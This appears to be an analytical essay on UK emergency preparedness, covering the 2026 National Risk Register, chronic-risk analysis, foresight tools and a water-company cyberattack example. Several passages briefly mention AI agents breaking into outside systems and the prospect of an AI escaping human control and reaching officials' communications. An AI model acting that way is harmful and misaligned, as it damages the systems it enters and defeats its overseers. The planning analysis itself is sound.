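The committee wanted the government to stop trying to forecast and reduce individual risks, and to build general resilience instead. The COVID-19 pandemic supports this recommendation only in part. Spare hospital beds would help in almost any emergency, but containing a disease requires knowing how it spreads, so somebody also has to think about particular hazards.

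### The register of July 2026

The latest edition, published on 14 July 2026, has 95 entries, of which 87 are standalone risks and eight are linked scenarios. In its guide, the government names seven new risks:

- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- other national disruption to data infrastructure
- "digital resilience failure", a mass computer outage like the one CrowdStrike caused in 2024
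- interference in democratic processes
- serious disruption of the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas network

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) also gives the total as seven but mentions a cyberattack on police systems, so the two documents together list eight. Officials removed the loss of Russian gas from the register because Britain now relies on it less.

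Most of the new entries concern dependence on computers, and several follow past events. Officials drew on the CrowdStrike outage and reported attacks on water companies. They also revised the power cut scenario after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from events is sensible, but a weakness found this way is listed only after it has harmed someone.

Officials raised the impact score for an older entry, failure of the water supply, to the maximum of 5 after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than they had expected. The score rose because they had learned more about what depends on water, not because the hazard had changed. The mapping stage of a vulnerability assessment is meant to identify such dependencies.

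In April, Berry and three other MPs asked the government to add risks from Britain's lack of "digital sovereignty" to the register (Berry, 2026, *Calling for changes to the national risk register*). The new entries partly meet this request because they cover outages and attacks, but none covers a foreign company or government deliberately withdrawing a service, which was one of the Swedish committee's worries in 1979.

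### Slow risks, and where AI fits

The UK government divides risks into acute ones, such as a flood, and chronic ones, which cause damage gradually over many years. In July 2025 it published its first study of chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The study covers 26 risks in seven themes: security, technology, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. One risk, the use of end-to-end encryption, is listed without a chapter because its analysis was still under review.

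Officials thought probability estimates would not work well for such risks. They gathered evidence on the current state of each one, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped which risks were likely to affect one another. The five technology risks include AI, cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms, and the dominance of a few global companies.

Much of AI's importance in the analysis comes from how it combines with other risks. In the first step of the instructions, readers pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write a short story about how these could affect their organisation. There are 2,600 ways to choose three risks out of 26, so a random choice can produce combinations nobody had considered.

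The worked example combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages. In it, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Companies try to hire more security staff, but there aren't enough qualified people, so many firms remain exposed. The readers then extend the story in stages to twenty years and beyond, look for gaps in their current defences, and choose three measures to start with.

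The exercise is cheap and well designed, but it doesn't show which scenario to spend money on first. The analysis also describes risks at only one point in time. The government plans a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. That may be soon enough for soil pollution, but the AI chapter was written before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

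Since publishing the analysis, the government has required the owners of acute risks to show how AI and other chronic risks could make those acute risks worse. This helps where AI makes a familiar attack faster or easier, but works less well for a sudden event that AI causes by itself, such as a loss of control.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next public risk register would include loss of control of AI. Replying for the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science and technology department had a separate AI risk register, which includes such scenarios. He did not promise to add them to the public register, and they are not among the risks added in July. Narayan (2026), a minister in the science and technology department, was asked how the government coordinated its preparations for a loss of control. His answer, in *Artificial Intelligence*,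 described research by the AI Security Institute, up to £27 million for work on alignment, and possible legislation, but mentioned no response plan or exercise.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out loss of control, because nobody can give it a well-founded score and the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, "regardless of their cause". For example, a town without electricity needs generators whether a storm or an AI cut the power.

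But the flu plans show the limits of this approach. Preparing to handle the dead, a task common to different emergencies, did nothing to contain the virus. An AI that was still acting would also need to be contained, and officials would have to know who could disconnect it and which of their own communications it might have reached. Adding one carefully described scenario to the public register would at least make someone responsible for answering these questions, even if the scenario's likelihood score were mostly guesswork.

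### What each tool contributes

Emergency planners have several tools for looking ahead, and each one helps with a different question.

| Tool | Question | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | What is happening that most experts haven't noticed? | Most early signs come to nothing |
| Forecasting | How likely is it, and by when? | New technologies have a short record |
| Scenarios | In what different ways could things develop? | A vivid story can seem more likely than it is |
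| Vulnerability assessment | What would fail in each future, and why? | Assessors can miss a dependency |
| Exercises and red teams | Do the remedies work? | Participants test only the situation somebody chose |

*Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare, 2023), written for the European Commission, describes several foresight methods. In horizon scanning, people collect and assess signs of new developments whose potential is not yet widely recognised. In a Delphi survey, a panel of experts answers questions in one or more rounds to try to reach a consensus about the future. Planners can also "stress test" a strategy by checking its assumptions against several scenarios.

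They argue that an organisation can look ahead properly only by combining such methods. They were advising a body that funds inventions, so this is indirect evidence about emergencies, but the British experience suggests the same conclusion. If experts disagree about a new technology, a Delphi survey that pushes them towards consensus can hide the disagreement, which a planner needs to know about.

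The tools work best when planners use them in a repeating cycle, because an exercise often reveals a weakness that they then have to assess. Planners who have a good model of the system can use robust decision making to combine the work on scenarios and vulnerabilities, as in planning for the Colorado River, but emergency planners rarely have such a model.

### An attack on a water company, tool by tool

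The new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure shows how the tools could work together on a risk that AI makes worse. In the register's scenario, as Infosecurity Magazine summarises it, an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive software. Staff can no longer monitor or control the equipment. Many people lose their water supply, and recovery could take several months.

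Horizon scanners would have been watching AI's growing ability to find software flaws, which was obvious by the summer of 2026. Forecasters would try to turn this into a probability. The register puts the chance of such an attack within two years at 5–25%. That range is wide, but it may still be too narrow because the technology is changing so fast.

Planners could use five scenarios about AI in 2030 that the Government Office for Science wrote in 2023. They describe the country rather than any one company, but each has fairly clear implications for water.

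| Scenario for 2030 | What it could mean for a water company |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI: powerful, freely available agents cause harm through misuse and accidents | An agent might damage the company without anyone having chosen it as a target |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce: companies automate many jobs | Few staff remain who can run the pumps by hand |
| AI "Wild West": many actors use AI tools, and crime spreads | Frequent attacks, some by people with little skill |
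| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge: people depend on very capable systems that are hard to check | The company relies on an AI it doesn't understand |
| AI Disappoints: progress stalls | Mostly familiar attacks on old equipment |

A vulnerability assessor would then look for what fails in each future. Manual control of the pumps would help in all five, but in the second the company may have lost the people who could operate them by hand. The remedy therefore includes training and keeping those people.

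The assessor would also consider the company's customers and its neighbouring companies. Schools, hospitals and care homes can stay open for a while with bottled water and tankers, but the government warns in its guide that the usual arrangements may be overwhelmed if hundreds of thousands of customers lose their supply. Two neighbouring companies might be relying on the same tankers. If they also use the same control software, an attacker could disable both companies at once.

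An exercise would show whether the manual controls work. Suppose an attack would stop the water for 60 days without them and 10 days with them, and the company finds in an exercise that staff can take over only half the time. The average stoppage after an attack is then 35 days. Multiplying this by the chance of an attack within two years gives the expected number of days without water over that period.

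| Chance of an attack | No manual controls | Controls always work | Controls work half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 days | 0.5 days | 1.75 days |
| 25% | 15 days | 2.5 days | 8.75 days |

With reliable controls, a company's expected losses are five times as high at the top of the forecast range as at the bottom. Controls that work only half the time make expected losses three and a half times as high at either end of the range. Finding out whether the controls work, which a company can do in a weekend, is therefore worth nearly as much as narrowing the forecast.

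Britain has not publicly followed an AI risk through all these stages. Its largest recent exercise, PEGASUS, rehearsed a pandemic over three main days in autumn 2025. National departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners took part, and officials used the early findings in a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. They expect to publish the full report in winter 2026. In 2027, another large exercise, ALBISTON SHADOW, will rehearse "hybrid" attacks on the country, which can include sabotage, disinformation and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Its exact scenario will stay secret.

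A smaller exercise suggests what officials might learn. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals use for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake. Participants also struggled to decide when a wave of attacks stops being routine and becomes a national crisis. In the second round, a rival model appears that is just as capable, has few safeguards and is free to download, so pressure on the first company no longer helps.

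These questions concern authority and timing, and would not have come up in a list of technical weaknesses. A government could settle some of them in advance, for instance by agreeing how many hospitals or water companies must be under attack to trigger a national response.

AI can also complicate an emergency that it did not cause. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports on a study by a centre at the Alan Turing Institute, which found that people increasingly use AI to spread falsehoods and incite violence after events such as terrorist attacks. The centre wants a dedicated response strategy. In the meantime, organisers could add fake videos of officials to an exercise about a flood or power cut.

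### What changed and what didn't

The government has addressed much of the criticism. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The health security agency, UKHSA, still considers respiratory infections the greatest threat, but its risk assessment also covers diseases spread by insects, contact, food and blood. Officials now assess the risks of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, and the Chronic Risks Analysis covers longer periods.

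The Cabinet Office now shares the lead on risks that would affect the whole of society, instead of leaving one department in charge. It has also developed software that shows how risks interact. In 2026, for the first time, a red team challenged the government's internal review of its 23 emergency response capabilities. The Cabinet Office has not published the details but says officials are addressing "systemic findings", which suggests the red team found problems.

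One of the basic flaws, the reliance on a single scenario for each risk, will take longer to correct. Officials are still reviewing whether to consider several, and will apply the results only from 2027, seven years after the pandemic exposed the flaw. The UK government (2025) says it has also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on an alternative method that considers the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios. This method would be closer to a vulnerability assessment than anything in the present register.

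Ministers rejected two of the COVID-19 Inquiry's main proposals. They thought a single strategy for the whole United Kingdom would be unwieldy, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run many of their own services. They also refused to create an independent statutory body to examine the country's preparedness, arguing that existing auditors and new panels of outside experts would be enough. The panels were supposed to start work in April 2026, but by July the government had completed a pilot and had not launched the full programme.

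The panels may give good advice, but the Cabinet Office arranges them, and departments can accept their recommendations and then do nothing, which is roughly what happened after Cygnus. A permanent body could report each year on which lessons had not been acted on, making it harder for ministers to drop the subject. The government has promised to publish the panels' conclusions and its response, except where secrecy prevents it. If it does so every year, a new body would add less.

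Preparations also vary between risks. The National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that officials in central government don't fully know how different sectors would respond to severe space weather, such as a solar storm that damages power grids and satellites. Officials have run few exercises on it, which limits their understanding of the vulnerabilities.

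*Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November by the new House of Lords National Resilience Committee, repeats one of the main complaints of 2021, that most plans deal with one emergency at a time although several could happen together or set each other off. The committee was also shocked to learn that Britain's last antibiotics factory had closed in 2025, and that nine retailers sell about 94.5% of the food bought in supermarkets.

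The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) calls for a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, and for regular stress tests that involve several sectors at once. The tests look more useful, because a minister could coordinate the existing plans without discovering that two water companies and a hospital were all relying on the same tankers, while a joint test would probably reveal this quickly.
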